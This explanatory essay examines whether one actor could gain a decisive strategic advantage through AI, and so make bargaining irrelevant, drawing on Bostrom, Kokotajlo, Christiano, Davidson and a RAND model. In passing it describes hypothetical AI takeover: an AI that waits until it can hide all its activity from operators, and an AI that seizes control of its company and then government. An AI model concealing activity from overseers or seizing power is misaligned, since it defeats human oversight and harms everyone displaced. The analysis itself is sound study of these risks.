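# Decisive strategic advantage and the case against relying on bargaining for AI safety

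## What is a decisive strategic advantage, and why might it end bargaining?

"Bargaining-based safety" covers proposals that rely on agreements to keep the world safe as advanced AI arrives. The parties could be states, AI companies or AI systems themselves, and they would divide power and resources. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* uses "bargaining" for any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, including litigation, diplomacy between national AI projects and the norms for settling space. Company leaders have begun to call for joint restraint. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up (Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026). The heads of several rival firms soon voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer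 scientists urged the US government to back an international effort to build the necessary tools.

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* sets out a current version of the approach for AI systems. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they began with. In one example, two AI systems commit in advance to simulate the war and honor its result, instead of fighting it, if talks fail. Both sides avoid the destruction, but the method is designed to leave their bargaining power unchanged. A party certain to lose the real war would presumably lose the simulated one too.

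A lead so large that the actor holding it needs nobody's consent is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. People bargain with those whose consent or cooperation they need, so skeptics of bargaining argue that an actor with such a lead has no reason to make a deal or to keep an old one.

### Advantage and singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage". In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defines it as a lead, in technology and other respects, large enough for an AI project to gain "complete world domination". This is a high bar. Mateusz, of the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but still failed to impose the political outcomes it wanted. A lead that would win a war with heavy losses, or only improve one side's negotiating position, does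 not meet the definition, and the two sides would still have plenty to bargain over.

A company, a state or an AI system could hold a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom thinks a project that controlled the first superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, would probably have one. He adds that the power would lie more immediately with the system itself, which might act against the people who built it.

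Under Bostrom's definition, an actor can have a decisive strategic advantage even if it would never use it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes that an actor should qualify only if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to halt everyone else's progress toward stronger technology. By that standard, a democracy with a weapon it would never fire does not qualify. Bostrom's definition suits the dispute over bargaining better, because the dispute is largely about whether an actor that could take everything would do so.

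If it did, the result would be a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses the word for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territorial allocation. A singleton need not be a tyranny. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine and a moral code so widely adopted that it enforces itself. A singleton could also contain many independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. All singletons can solve global coordination problems such as arms races.

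Bargaining could itself produce a singleton. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts a strong set of global norms as a singleton if they include effective means of enforcement, and states could in principle negotiate such norms. The skeptics fear a singleton that one actor creates alone.

### The argument in three premises

The case against relying on bargains runs as follows.

1. One actor will probably get far enough ahead of all the others to hold a decisive strategic advantage.
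2. An actor that can take everything gains nothing by sharing.
3. Promises that the actor made earlier, when it was weaker, will not bind it.

Bargaining therefore fails when it matters most, at the moment when one party could overrule the rest.

Bostrom argues for something close to premise 1. In 2019, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo also argued that even a gradual transition to advanced AI carried at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage. That is a serious risk, but 30% or more is a weaker claim than "probably", and Kokotajlo later withdrew a key step of his argument.

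The skeptic adds premise 2, that sharing gains the winner nothing. Neither Bostrom nor Kokotajlo asserts it. Bostrom argues only that a superintelligent holder would be more likely than a human one to use its advantage. Kokotajlo was mainly worried about an AI with the wrong goals inside the leading project, and thought that a human project with a well-behaved AI might hold back and, for example, help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized projects. The blogger Scott Alexander comes close to premise 2 in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, which compares superintelligence to an early monopoly on nuclear weapons and concludes that whoever gets it first has "a strong incentive to use it", perhaps through a bloodless change of regime.

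Premise 3, also the skeptic's addition, describes a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because a party that will later be stronger cannot credibly promise to keep it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, 2025) lists commitment problems among seven factors that can lead AI systems into conflict or other failures. Bostrom does not state the premise, but he illustrates it with a story about the 1986 Reykjavík summit. Ronald Reagan offered to share the technology of the planned American missile defense with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev thought the offer was a ruse, since the Americans would not share even their technology for milking cows. Whether Reagan was sincere made no difference to the outcome. But the two powers were roughly matched, so the story shows how doubt about future sharing can prevent a deal, not how a far stronger party would behave.

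### Takeoff speed and the gap between rivals

To support premise 1, Bostrom compares how long the takeoff lasts with how much time separates the rival projects. The takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

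To estimate the typical lag between competitors, Bostrom looks at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed. The second country trailed the first by about 49 months with the fission bomb, 36 with the fusion bomb, 4 with satellite launches, 1 with human spaceflight, 4 with intercontinental missiles and 60 with missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. From these cases he takes a few months to a few years as typical.

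A lag of that size is longer than an entire fast takeoff, so the first project would finish before the second began its own, and it would have no rival at its level. A slow takeoff would last much longer than the lag, so several projects would advance together and none would get far enough ahead to overrule the others. Bostrom writes that a moderate takeoff could easily go either way.

Bostrom then adds that a leading project could pull decisively ahead even if its takeoff overlaps with a rival's. In his example, a takeoff lasts a year and one project starts six months before its nearest rival. The first nine months bring an AI only to what he calls the crossover, the point after which the system contributes more to its own improvement than all outside effort combined. The last three months take it to strong superintelligence. The leader therefore finishes three months before the rival reaches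 the crossover, and it can use that time to disable the rival's project. Bostrom compares the projects to two cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens once the first passes the top and speeds down the other side.

The expectation that progress would speed up in this way comes from a simple model. Bostrom treats the rate of improvement as a fraction: the effort applied to the system ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). In one illustration the outside effort is a constant *c*, the system's own effort equals its capability *I*, and recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. After the crossover this gives

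d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) × *I*

Bostrom's model leaves out the system's own effort before the crossover, and capability doubles every 18 months. The first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, and within 17.9 months capability has grown a thousandfold. By the same equation, a rival following the same path six months behind would then be at only about four times the crossover level. Bostrom offers the curve only as an illustration. Growth would flatten near physical limits, and he says the shape of the recalcitrance curve around the human level is not well known. He still thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one.

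The historical gaps make a lead of several months look ordinary, and that part of the case for premise 1 is fairly safe, although six contests between two superpowers are a small sample. Bostrom admits that large software projects might be a closer analogy, and that typical lags for them are hard to establish because developers release software in installments and rival products are difficult to compare. The case therefore depends mainly on the speed and shape of the takeoff, on which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano disagree with him. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, systems built like today's language models will probably need months to years to become strongly superintelligent. Bostrom would class that as a moderate takeoff, for which his analysis gives no firm answer.

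### From advantage to singleton

Suppose that premise 1 holds and one actor has the advantage. Bostrom uses the American nuclear monopoly as a test case for what happens next. The United States built the atomic bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in 1949. Between those dates and for some time afterwards, the United States may have had a decisive military advantage or been able to get one.

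The United States had two ways to turn its nuclear monopoly into a singleton. One was preventive war, which meant building up its arsenal, then threatening, and if necessary launching, a first strike to destroy the industrial capacity behind any rival's nuclear program. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, and John von Neumann, co-creator of game theory, each advocated a version of this. Some senior officers also favored it, according to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, but the idea never got past a strategy exercise. President Eisenhower, who faced the question in the 1950s, recoiled at the expected deaths: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

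The other way was to trade the nuclear monopoly for an international authority, which the United States tried to do in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, a United Nations agency would have controlled uranium and thorium mining and nuclear technology. The permanent members of the Security Council would have lost their vetoes in nuclear matters, so that no great power could block its own punishment. Stalin saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies. He rejected the plan, and the arms race followed.

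The episode gives the skeptics only limited support. Contrary to premise 2, the actor closest to a decisive advantage declined to use it and offered to share control. But the bargain failed because the weaker side refused it, distrusting an institution that its rivals would dominate. It is also doubtful that the advantage was decisive. One participant in the reading group's discussion of the chapter argued that losing a few cities might not have crippled the Soviet Union, which had already recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing capacity to Germany in 1941 and 1942.

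Bostrom asks what restrains human leaders in such a position and whether it would also restrain an AI. The first restraint is that human aims are bounded. A person will rarely stake everything on a fifty-fifty chance of doubling it, and a state will not risk all its territory for a ten percent chance of expanding it tenfold. In both gambles, the average result equals the stake. An AI could value the thousandth unit of resources as much as the first, in which case it would be indifferent to these gambles and would accept them at slightly better odds.

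People are also cautious in ways that have little to do with calculation. They settle for good enough, treat some acts as forbidden whatever the benefit, or behave as their role requires. Uncertainty also discourages irreversible, unprecedented steps, since successful revolutions often fail to deliver what their leaders promised. Bostrom replies that an artificial agent need not follow such rules and that a superintelligence might predict the outcome more accurately.

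Internal rivalry also restrains groups from seizing power. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power and shut out the rest, then thirty-five of the sixty can do the same to the other twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five to the remaining fifteen. Each member therefore has a reason to defend the existing rules. A unified AI would not face this problem, but advanced AI may not be unified. KatjaGrace (2014) observes in *Superintelligence 7* that different parties across society may control different copies of the same system, in which case even enormous total capability gives no one a strategic advantage.

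The last item on Bostrom's list is the harm a takeover would cause. A nuclear war of conquest would have done almost unthinkable harm. But a nation with a vast technological lead might disarm every other country at the press of a button, without killing or injuring anyone, or persuade most people in those countries to lay down their arms. This reason for restraint would then be weaker for humans as well as for AI, so the American example is a poor guide to how a human government with that much power would act.

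These comparisons support a weaker conclusion than premise 2. Most of them show that an AI might lack a given restraint. How likely that is depends on what the AI wants, which Bostrom leaves to later chapters. He concludes only that a future power with superintelligence and a sufficiently large advantage is more likely than past leaders to form a singleton. He does not assume that this would be bad, and he sees no clear moral objection if the power replaced national rivalries with a fair and representative world government.

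Bostrom had raised the question of fairness earlier in *What is a Singleton?*, which lists extreme inequality among the outcomes a singleton could help to avoid. For example, a single state, group or individual might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources. The winner might then form its own singleton. Bostrom remarks that a singleton created before anybody held such a lead could have distributed the benefits more fairly.

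## Could one actor get that far ahead if AI progress is gradual?

Bostrom's analysis leaves open the case of a takeoff that lasts months or years. Many people who expect such a takeoff also expect a multipolar outcome, in which several actors of comparable power persist and none can overrule the rest. Premise 1 would then be false, and every actor would still need to bargain with somebody.

### Why rivals might keep up

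Robin Hanson argued for this view in a 2014 review of *Superintelligence*. He accepted that machines would eventually outdo people at nearly all mental work, but he doubted that a single project with a tiny share of the world's resources could go within weeks from being weaker than one person with ordinary tools to being able to take over the world. Such a project would have to improve software faster than everybody else combined. But a team that finds an improvement usually sells access to it, which pays for its next project and lets others build on the result. If better software makes software easier to write, outsiders benefit nearly as much as the project does. The project could keep its discoveries secret, but it would then give up revenue it needs to grow.

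Hanson also thinks of intelligence as an average over many separate skills, so no single discovery could raise all of them at once. He imagines someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and pictures a blacksmith forging it alone, when it actually took thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

This picture of intelligence has held up less well than the economic argument. Hanson thought software might rival human abilities in centuries. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had debated him on the subject in 2008, draws the opposite lesson from human evolution in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of a later debate. He argues that a modest change in design can improve performance in many fields at once, because natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping stone handaxes, and the same brains could later design nuclear plants. But a project that found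 such a change would still have to keep it from its rivals, and Hanson's point about trade applies equally to that problem.

Paul Christiano took over the gradualist case from Hanson, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In a 2018 essay, Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Hanson had put the doubling time in 2014 at fifteen years. Christiano reasons that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that has almost as large an economic and military effect. The leader's rivals would therefore have systems nearly as good as the leader's. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of notes on the debate, reconstructs the rest of the argument, which is that the runners-up could fight back fairly effectively and would soon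 reach the level the leader had when the fight began.

Yudkowsky argues that similar technology need not give similar power. Chimpanzees share most of the design of the human brain but have far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. His second example is an AI that has reason to wait while it can hide only 95 percent of its activity from its operators, but can act once it can hide everything. Christiano answers the first example by noting that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will try to make every generation of AI as useful as possible. That is a fair reply about products on the market, but it is weaker for abilities such as concealment, where nearly succeeding may be worth little. Issawiki suggests that both men could be right in turn, with gradual change up to some threshold and a sudden jump after it.

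### Kokotajlo's case for a decisive lead

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) assumes that the future will be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", a slogan he had heard from Christiano. This is what both of them mean by a soft, or gradual, takeoff. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30 percent chance of a decisive advantage in a takeoff of this kind.

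Kokotajlo claims that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest state would have rated at least 400 Elo points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. On the Elo scale, which is used in chess, a player with a 400-point lead wins about 90 percent of the time. He imagines Germany as it was in 1939 fighting the world of 1910. Most of his evidence is military. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He concludes that a great power 30 years ahead of all the others could have conquered them.

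Readers of the post questioned this. One argued that the Germany of 1939, transported to 1910, would soon run short of fuel and steel because the 1910 economy could not supply enough of either. Kokotajlo thought the Germans could seize western Europe first, but he conceded that the critic might be right. Another reader objected that the 30-year figure comes from great powers, which already held a large share of the world's resources. A project spending a billion dollars a year would have only about 1/100,000 of the world's resources, and would presumably need a much longer lead. Kokotajlo agreed that the figure should vary with size, but replied that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with less than 1/100,000 of the region's income and ruled it three years later. But Cortés had many local allies, and the diseases his men carried killed people who had no immunity, so the conquest is weak evidence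 for what a technological lead can do on its own.

If progress runs 10 times faster than in the industrial era, 3 years bring as much change as 30 years did then. If it runs 100 times faster, 0.3 years bring the same change. Kokotajlo infers that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be decisive during a gradual takeoff, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

He then answers Hanson's objection that the leader would have to out-innovate the world. In his model, each project decides whether to publish a discovery or hoard it, and each can use all public discoveries plus its own private ones. Suppose ten projects each make 10 discoveries a year. Nine of them publish half, and the tenth publishes nothing. The public pool grows by 45 discoveries a year. Each of the nine gains those 45 plus the 5 it kept private, or 50. The hoarder gains 45 plus its own 10, or 55. It pulls further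 ahead every year even though it makes only a tenth of the world's discoveries.

A project that hoards its AI advances needs to keep them secret and stay funded. Kokotajlo expects leaks and successful spying to increase only a little while research speeds up 10 to 100 times, because people will still work in ordinary companies and governments and use much the same internet. He notes that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. AI companies often go years without a profit, and DeepMind was losing roughly a billion dollars a year for its parent company at the time. Kokotajlo thought investors, a parent company or a government could fund a leading project for about five years.

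In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff. The front-runner starts a year ahead, but leaks, spying and sales cut its lead to six months. Kokotajlo equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the industrial era. However, if progress is 10 to 100 times faster than it was then, six months corresponds to 5 to 50 years, and the lead reaches his 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times faster.

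### Hoarding, trade and coalitions

Christiano replied in the comments that the model leaves out trade. Most projects use other people's private innovations by paying for them, and a project can pay only if it sells something itself. A project that hoarded its innovations would earn less, so it would have less to spend on equipment and on its rivals' technology. Christiano also thought that AI progress depended mostly on computing power, energy, data and other software, and much less on the insights of a few brilliant people. Keeping insights secret would not get a project the chips and electricity it needs.

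Kokotajlo answered that this was true only in the long run, and that investors might fund a promising project for several years. He later saw a problem with relying on investors, because when AI is expanding the economy very quickly, an investor rich enough to fund the leading project one year may be poor compared with its rivals' backers a few years later. A hoarder's lead might then shrink along with its share of the world's money, even if it still knew more than anyone else.

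Another commenter suggested that a hoarder could still earn revenue by selling the use of its technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. The hoarder would then be an ordinary business, which is close to Christiano's picture of a firm with far better technology growing dominant by selling products. Kokotajlo doubted that a firm could take over the world that way, because a government would tax or nationalize it, or competitors would copy it, before it got that far.

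The two came closest to agreeing about states. A government can tax a whole booming economy and spend the money on a secret project, which then grows with the economy without selling anything. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead of the others technologically and win a war easily, and that this could happen faster and faster as progress accelerates. He had doubts about companies. To own more computing power than everyone else combined, a project would need a large fraction of the world's spending, and at that point he would call it a coalition of states.

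The projects behind a leader might join forces against it. During the Industrial Revolution, other countries could have united to deny their technology to any country that hoarded its own. Kokotajlo thinks this would be harder with AI. A coalition would have to keep its discoveries secret from the leader across many organizations, and it could do so only by putting a few people in charge. It would then be a single project, able to gain a decisive advantage itself. He also observes that the second- to tenth-strongest states together could usually overpower the strongest, but they seldom unite. He expected the AI projects to form two or three coalitions of nearly equal strength. That forecast is hard to reconcile with his main argument, because two or three nearly equal blocs would be a multipolar outcome, and they would have strong reasons to negotiate.

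### The mistake in the argument

In January 2021 Kokotajlo withdrew the argument. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) restates it in numbered steps and finds the error in the fifth, the claim that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years has a reasonable chance of lasting through a few years of takeoff. He had confused two measures of a lead. Commenters had often attacked that step, but as far as he could tell none had caught this mistake.

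The ideas lead is the number of useful discoveries the leader has and the follower lacks. The clock-time lead is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current position. It equals the ideas lead divided by the number of ideas the follower gains each year. If the leader has hoarded 30 ideas, for example, its clock-time lead in years is 30 divided by the follower's yearly gain.

| Pace of progress | Ideas the follower gains per year | Clock-time lead from 30 ideas | Lead needed for conquest |
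|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial era | 10 | 3 years | 30 years |
| 10 times faster | 100 | 0.3 years | 3 years |
| 100 times faster | 1,000 | 0.03 years | 0.3 years |

Kokotajlo reduced the required lead from 30 years to 3 to account for faster progress, but he assumed that the leader would still be 3 years ahead. At the faster pace, the same 30 ideas would put it only 0.3 years ahead, a tenth of the lead it needs. A 3-year lead would require 300 ideas.

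Whether the leader can get that far ahead depends on how much of its progress comes from its own ideas. If all projects keep their ideas to themselves, the leader's larger stock of ideas lets it discover new ones faster, and its lead in ideas grows in proportion to the overall pace of progress. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one behind the other. The distance between them increases, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

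Projects do not hoard everything, however. Kokotajlo next supposes that the leader makes only 10 percent of its new discoveries in-house and takes the rest from public research. If both projects gain 90 public ideas a year at the tenfold pace, while the leader adds 10 of its own and the follower 9, the leader's advantage grows from 30 ideas to 31 after a year, but the follower could close that gap in less than four months. Kokotajlo concludes that holding a 3-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a 3-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century.

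Other forces help a leader stay ahead. A known front-runner attracts talent and investment, its users supply it with data, and a big company can lobby for regulations that keep competitors out. Kokotajlo thinks these forces would have to be very strong to offset the automatic shrinkage.

A commenter then asked whether the ability to take over the world might depend on the ideas lead and not on clock time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and admitted that his model was rough. But measuring the lead in ideas does not fix the original argument, because if the necessary clock-time lead shrinks exactly as fast as progress accelerates, the necessary ideas lead stays constant. In the example, the necessary lead is 300 ideas at every pace, so a leader with 30 falls short by either measure. The commenter's question is still useful, because what matters is whether the leader can increase its private stock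 of ideas tenfold before the takeoff ends.

Another reader thought the retraction went too far, since it changed the margins of the model but did not show that a decisive lead was impossible. Kokotajlo agreed that one was still possible, but held that the corrected argument pointed to nearly the opposite conclusion: the more widely AI research is distributed, the harder it is for anyone to gain a decisive advantage.

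### What Kokotajlo kept

He still stood by his historical claim that a 30-year lead would have been enough for conquest in the industrial era, and by its conversion to 0.3 to 3 years. He admitted he was confused, because his corrected model seemed to contradict his reading of history, in which rapid takeovers have happened many times and power has become steadily more concentrated.

He also kept the claim about leaks. During the Industrial Revolution, spies had decades to steal from an entire economy. England passed laws to keep its inventions at home, but entrepreneurs smuggled them out. In a gradual takeoff, a single company would have to guard its ideas for only a few years or months. One commenter added that if research accelerates more than spying does, a leader can hoard more ideas before any leak. Kokotajlo agreed that this would "probably" make a decisive advantage more likely than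 in the past, but he was unsure that it would outweigh the automatic shrinkage.

His later remarks make the claim about leaks look weaker. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez, in an interview for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, that it was "quite plausible" that China would steal the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) of a leading American model. He said security staff at the companies assumed Chinese spies had probably got in already. A follower with enough chips to run the stolen weights could gain years of accumulated discoveries at once. It would still lack the leader's skill in building the next model, and in a takeoff that lasts months it might have little time to learn.

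Finally, Kokotajlo thought that research might be distributed very unevenly. He guessed that if one company did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. (This figure is unrelated to the 30 percent probability in his original post.) He imagined the company gaining control of the US government through lobbying and activism enhanced by its technology, and perhaps some trickery, rather than through war. Most likely, its own AI systems would already have taken control of the company. Christiano's point that no firm could match a major state in resources has less force against a takeover from within.

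Kokotajlo gives no calculation for the 30 percent, but the example above allows a rough check. Suppose every other project publishes everything, the best case for a hoarder. At the tenfold pace, the public pool grows by 100 ideas a year, and a company doing 30 percent of all research would add about 43 of its own. Its ideas lead would take just over six years to grow from 30 to the necessary 300. At the hundredfold pace, it would take less than eight months. The guess is therefore believable near the top of Christiano's range of speeds but doubtful near the bottom, and it is less likely at any speed in that range if the other projects also hoard.

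## Do leads in AI grow or shrink?

Kokotajlo's corrected model compares research projects. Two newer analyses are about whole economies, and whether the country that leads in AI will pull further ahead or lose its lead once AI can do nearly all human work. Both are theoretical, but measurements from 2026 are relevant to some of their assumptions.

### How one country could outgrow the rest

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, describes how the leading country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without war, by growing until it produces almost everything. Davidson calls the ideas speculative, and he sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

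Davidson's first argument is about accelerating growth. In recent history, national output has doubled roughly every 30 years, and when two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their economies stays the same. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that automates both physical and mental work, could change this. A country could spend its output on making more labor, which would produce more output and pay for still more labor. Its growth rate would then rise with its size. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

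He illustrates the idea with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output and *k* is a constant. Suppose the leader starts at twice the follower's size. On this equation, its output becomes infinite at a certain date. Halfway to that date it is three times as large as the follower, 80 percent of the way it is six times as large, and 98 percent of the way it is 51 times as large. Real growth would flatten before then, but Davidson thinks that output could eventually double within weeks.

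However, countries that trade grow together, so the size that matters is the trading bloc's. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to leave the rest behind. Davidson thinks an AI leader might reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. (This is about right if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, since a share of one quarter cannot rise eightfold.) The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

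No country is self-sufficient. Advanced chips require machines from the Dutch company ASML. In Davidson's example, a sudden end to trade temporarily cuts every country's output by two-thirds. A leader with more than half of world output would keep its share and could then outgrow the others. Because it could keep its lead without a deal, it could refuse any trade that didn't preserve that lead. Bargaining would continue, but it would not stop the weaker side from falling behind.

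Davidson worries most about the objection that technology diffuses from leaders to others. China and Japan grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology that others had invented. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. A company that sells access to its AI lets customers train their own models on its outputs, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see how it works. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn more by working with other countries. German factories, for instance, would build advanced robots, which would build the next generation of robots in Germany.

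To prevent this, a government would have to block many profitable sales. Davidson thinks the most likely case is a US-led bloc that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also try. He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop diffusion, and he is unsure whether it would make that effort.

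His second argument is about unclaimed resources, above all in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest would have a far larger economy than any other country. If countries claimed space in proportion to their output, their shares would not change. But a country that temporarily produced 90 percent of world output could make that position permanent, because copying its technology later would not give other countries its share of the solar system.

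A single company would find all this harder. Davidson imagines one with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. It would have to double its capital every month to overtake everyone else within nine months. He expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, though he later found a faster pace more plausible if AI research had first accelerated sharply.

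### Would followers copy fast enough?

Kokotajlo disagreed with Davidson about diffusion and applied his earlier claim about leaks to copying as well. He argued that if AI made the leader's technology advance 100 times faster, foreign engineers would still work at human speed. They would need months or years to take apart and reproduce a new product, and it would be obsolete by then. He also expected spying to decline once AI systems in a data center had replaced the people who knew the secrets.

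Davidson asked why AI should speed up invention more than copying, when a copier can start from a finished product. Kokotajlo then realized that Davidson was picturing rivals with AI nearly as good as the leader's, while he himself was picturing rivals with only human engineers. Kokotajlo agreed that if Germany, France and Brazil had their own superintelligent AI, copying might also speed up almost a hundredfold.

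They then considered followers that are six months behind. Kokotajlo used the timeline of AI 2027, a scenario he helped write. In it, when the leader's AI research runs 100 times faster than normal, the AI of a project six months behind would still fall short of the best human researchers. Davidson estimated that the leader's advantage would be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also thought four times faster and were much smarter. He accepted that German companies using Chinese AI might well copy too slowly in that case.

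But Davidson expected the burst of software progress to run out, and followers to soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If the new robot economy took many more years to build, they could still catch up. Kokotajlo thought the two phases would overlap, and that the leader would own more than half of the world's useful physical capital before the followers' AI was good enough. Davidson agreed that this would be decisive, but he doubted that factories and robots could double every three months so soon.

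The leader might also need help from existing companies. ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could demand a large share of the profits. Davidson pointed out that ASML could wait six months and deal with the second-placed AI developer instead. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could hack ASML, buy it or pay its suppliers to switch sides. A sole American AI developer would want to stop foreign customers from using its AI to copy its products, but two evenly matched competitors might sell to them anyway.

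Kokotajlo argued that even Israel could outgrow the world with a six-month lead in AI, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. He then considered a case in which Israel had 5 percent of the world's computing power and the United States had more than ten times as much, and conceded that the United States would catch up quickly. Whether a lead grows or shrinks therefore depends largely on how good the followers' AI is during the fastest period of progress, which depends partly on their computing power.

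### RAND's model of economic dominance

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, combines these competing forces in one model. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when its gains reinforce themselves faster than a follower can catch up. This is a weaker condition than a decisive strategic advantage because it does not mean the leader can compel anyone by force.

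The model tracks three gaps between two blocs: the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and the hardware they have to run it. The leader gets a head start of 3 to 24 months, which then fades. If hardware is plentiful, the later course of the technology gap *x* and the deployment gap *z* follows two equations:

d*x*/d*t* = *ax* + *bz*

d*z*/d*t* = *cx* + *fz*

Copying makes *a* negative, and *f* is negative because markets become saturated and rivals adopt AI too. Each gap would then close if the other did not exist. But using AI widely yields data that improves it (*b*), and better AI spreads more widely (*c*). The gaps still grow if *bc* is greater than *af*. In one of Sytsma's examples, *a* and *f* are both −0.2 and *b* and *c* are both 0.9. Without the other, each gap would halve in about three and a half years, but *bc* is 0.81 and *af* is only 0.04, so the lead grows.

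Two other loops can have the same effect. If AI is good enough at improving AI, *a* becomes positive and the technology gap becomes self-reinforcing, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion. The leader can also spend its extra income on hardware and deploy more AI, which improves the technology and raises income again. A hardware shortage may slow the leader at first but later shut out a follower that cannot afford to keep up.

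Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values, in groups that differed in the length of the head start and the speed of investment. In each group, the two sides converged in 20 to 24 percent of simulations. In 39 to 62 percent, the leader became at least 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. In the rest, the two sides diverged slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years. A longer head start barely changed how often the two sides converged, but it made the 100-fold gap more common.

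These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew *a* uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five eighths of the simulations included an intelligence explosion, and all of those diverge. The upper limit rests on guesses, such as that a quarter of the leader's gain in speed would survive copying. Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion. Without one, a gap that large was rare, appearing in only 82 of the roughly 1,500 simulations in which *a* was negative (about 5 percent).

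Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader was five times richer. Under "full-stack denial", the stronger of two policies, the follower restricted the leader's access to advanced chips, supply chains and infrastructure.

| Strength of denial | 100-fold gap prevented, with an intelligence explosion | Average delay if not prevented | 100-fold gap prevented, without one | Average delay if not prevented |
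|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.0% | 0.4 years | 30.1% | 2.6 years |
| Medium | 6.2% | 0.9 years | 67.5% | 4.9 years |
| Strong | 11.5% | 1.3 years | 92.8% | 6.9 years |

The milder policy, which limits where the leader can sell and use its AI, prevented fewer than 1 percent of the 100-fold gaps in explosive cases and at most 19 percent in the others. Acting before the gap reached five to one helped in the explosive cases, where strong denial then prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps. Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than force, which fits the explosive cases better than the others. In the others, a strong late response succeeded three times as often as a weak late one.

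Denial also requires the follower to control something the leader needs. At present the United States both leads in AI and restricts China's access to advanced chips, so the leader is the one able to use denial.

The model assumes that AI can fully replace human labor and does what its operators intend. It leaves out alliances and political responses. In a variant where AI replaces people only partly, dominance remains possible but may take a different course. The model also assumes that copying does not become relatively easier as the gap widens. Sytsma acknowledges that if it did, the gap would generally settle at a very large but finite size.

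### How large are the leads now?

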